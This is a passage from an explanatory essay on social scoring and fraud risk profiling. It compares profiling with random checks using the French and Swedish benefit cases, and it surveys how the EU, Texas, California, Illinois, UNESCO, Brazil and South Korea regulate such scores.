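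Profiling has less of an advantage over random checks where mistakes are common. About 18% of files at the French family benefits fund contained a long overpayment, so even a perfect score could find one only five or six times as often as random checks would. Random checks also spread the burden evenly, whereas a score can send investigators to the same single mothers year after year. Whether that is worth finding fewer overpayments depends largely on what a check involves, since a request for one payslip is easier to impose on everyone than a home visit.

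Amnesty International asserts in *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) that data good enough for predicting fraud or crime "does not and will never exist". The evidence does not support a claim that strong. Sweden's model was more accurate for some groups than others, but that does not prove that every possible model must fail. Amnesty's request for proof that profiling works before a state subjects people to it is easier to defend.

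A middle course would be to regulate scoring. An agency could keep a score only if it beat random checks by enough to justify the unequal burden, used relevant data, and stayed open to outside auditors. The Swedish case shows that a score can be compared with random checks, since the agency had checked about 1,000 applications at random. But the agency had the figures for years and kept using the model, which shows the main weakness of this approach.

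### Rules outside the EU

Texas has a ban that closely follows the EU's wording. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids government bodies to use AI to give people a social score that leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, disproportionate treatment, or a violation of their legal rights. The ban does not cover companies, which do most of the US scoring described earlier. It also applies only if an agency intends to assign a social score, so the agency can argue that it meant only to estimate a risk. The state attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it.

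Other American states regulate particular decisions instead. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will require companies to notify people before using automated technology in place of human judgment for decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education or health care. People will be able to ask how the system reached its result and, in many cases, to opt out. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate or to use postal codes as a proxy for protected groups, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. Under these rules, a company can still rate someone's character if it gives notice and does not discriminate.

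In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. China was among them. Agreeing committed China to little, because the recommendation is not binding and does not define social scoring, so a government can endorse the principle and still claim that its own system is not social scoring.

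Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would stop public authorities from using a general score of people's behaviour or personality to limit their access to services illegitimately or disproportionately. The bill then went to the lower house. South Korea chose not to ban any AI practice. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, instead puts duties on providers of "high-impact" systems, including those used for hiring and loans.

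| Rule | What it forbids | What it only makes more open | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on social scoring | AI scores that cross contexts or punish out of proportion | – | Fixed rules, lawful scores for one purpose, national security |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | – | Hiring, credit and benefit scores, with some quality standards | Most customer scores and advertising |
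| Texas | Social scoring by government | – | Companies |
| California, from January 2027 | – | Automated decisions on jobs, housing and loans | Scores that only assist a human |
| Illinois | Discriminatory AI in employment | Employers' use of AI | Housing, credit and insurance |
| UNESCO recommendation | Nothing that a court could enforce | – | Everything, in law |
| Brazilian bill | General scores by public authorities | High-risk systems | – |

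The EU's high-risk duties are the only rules in the table that directly require a scoring system to be appropriately accurate, and they do not apply yet. A lender that relies on a worthless measure of conscientiousness can therefore comply with the Texas, California and Illinois rules. In Europe, it would have to persuade a regulator that the measure was relevant to credit.

The bans also do little to limit the state scoring that people fear most. The AI Act excludes systems used only for national security or defence, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Lavender. Texas cannot stop federal officials from reading visa applicants' posts. The applicants' main protection is still the First Amendment, which they have to invoke in court after the checks have begun.
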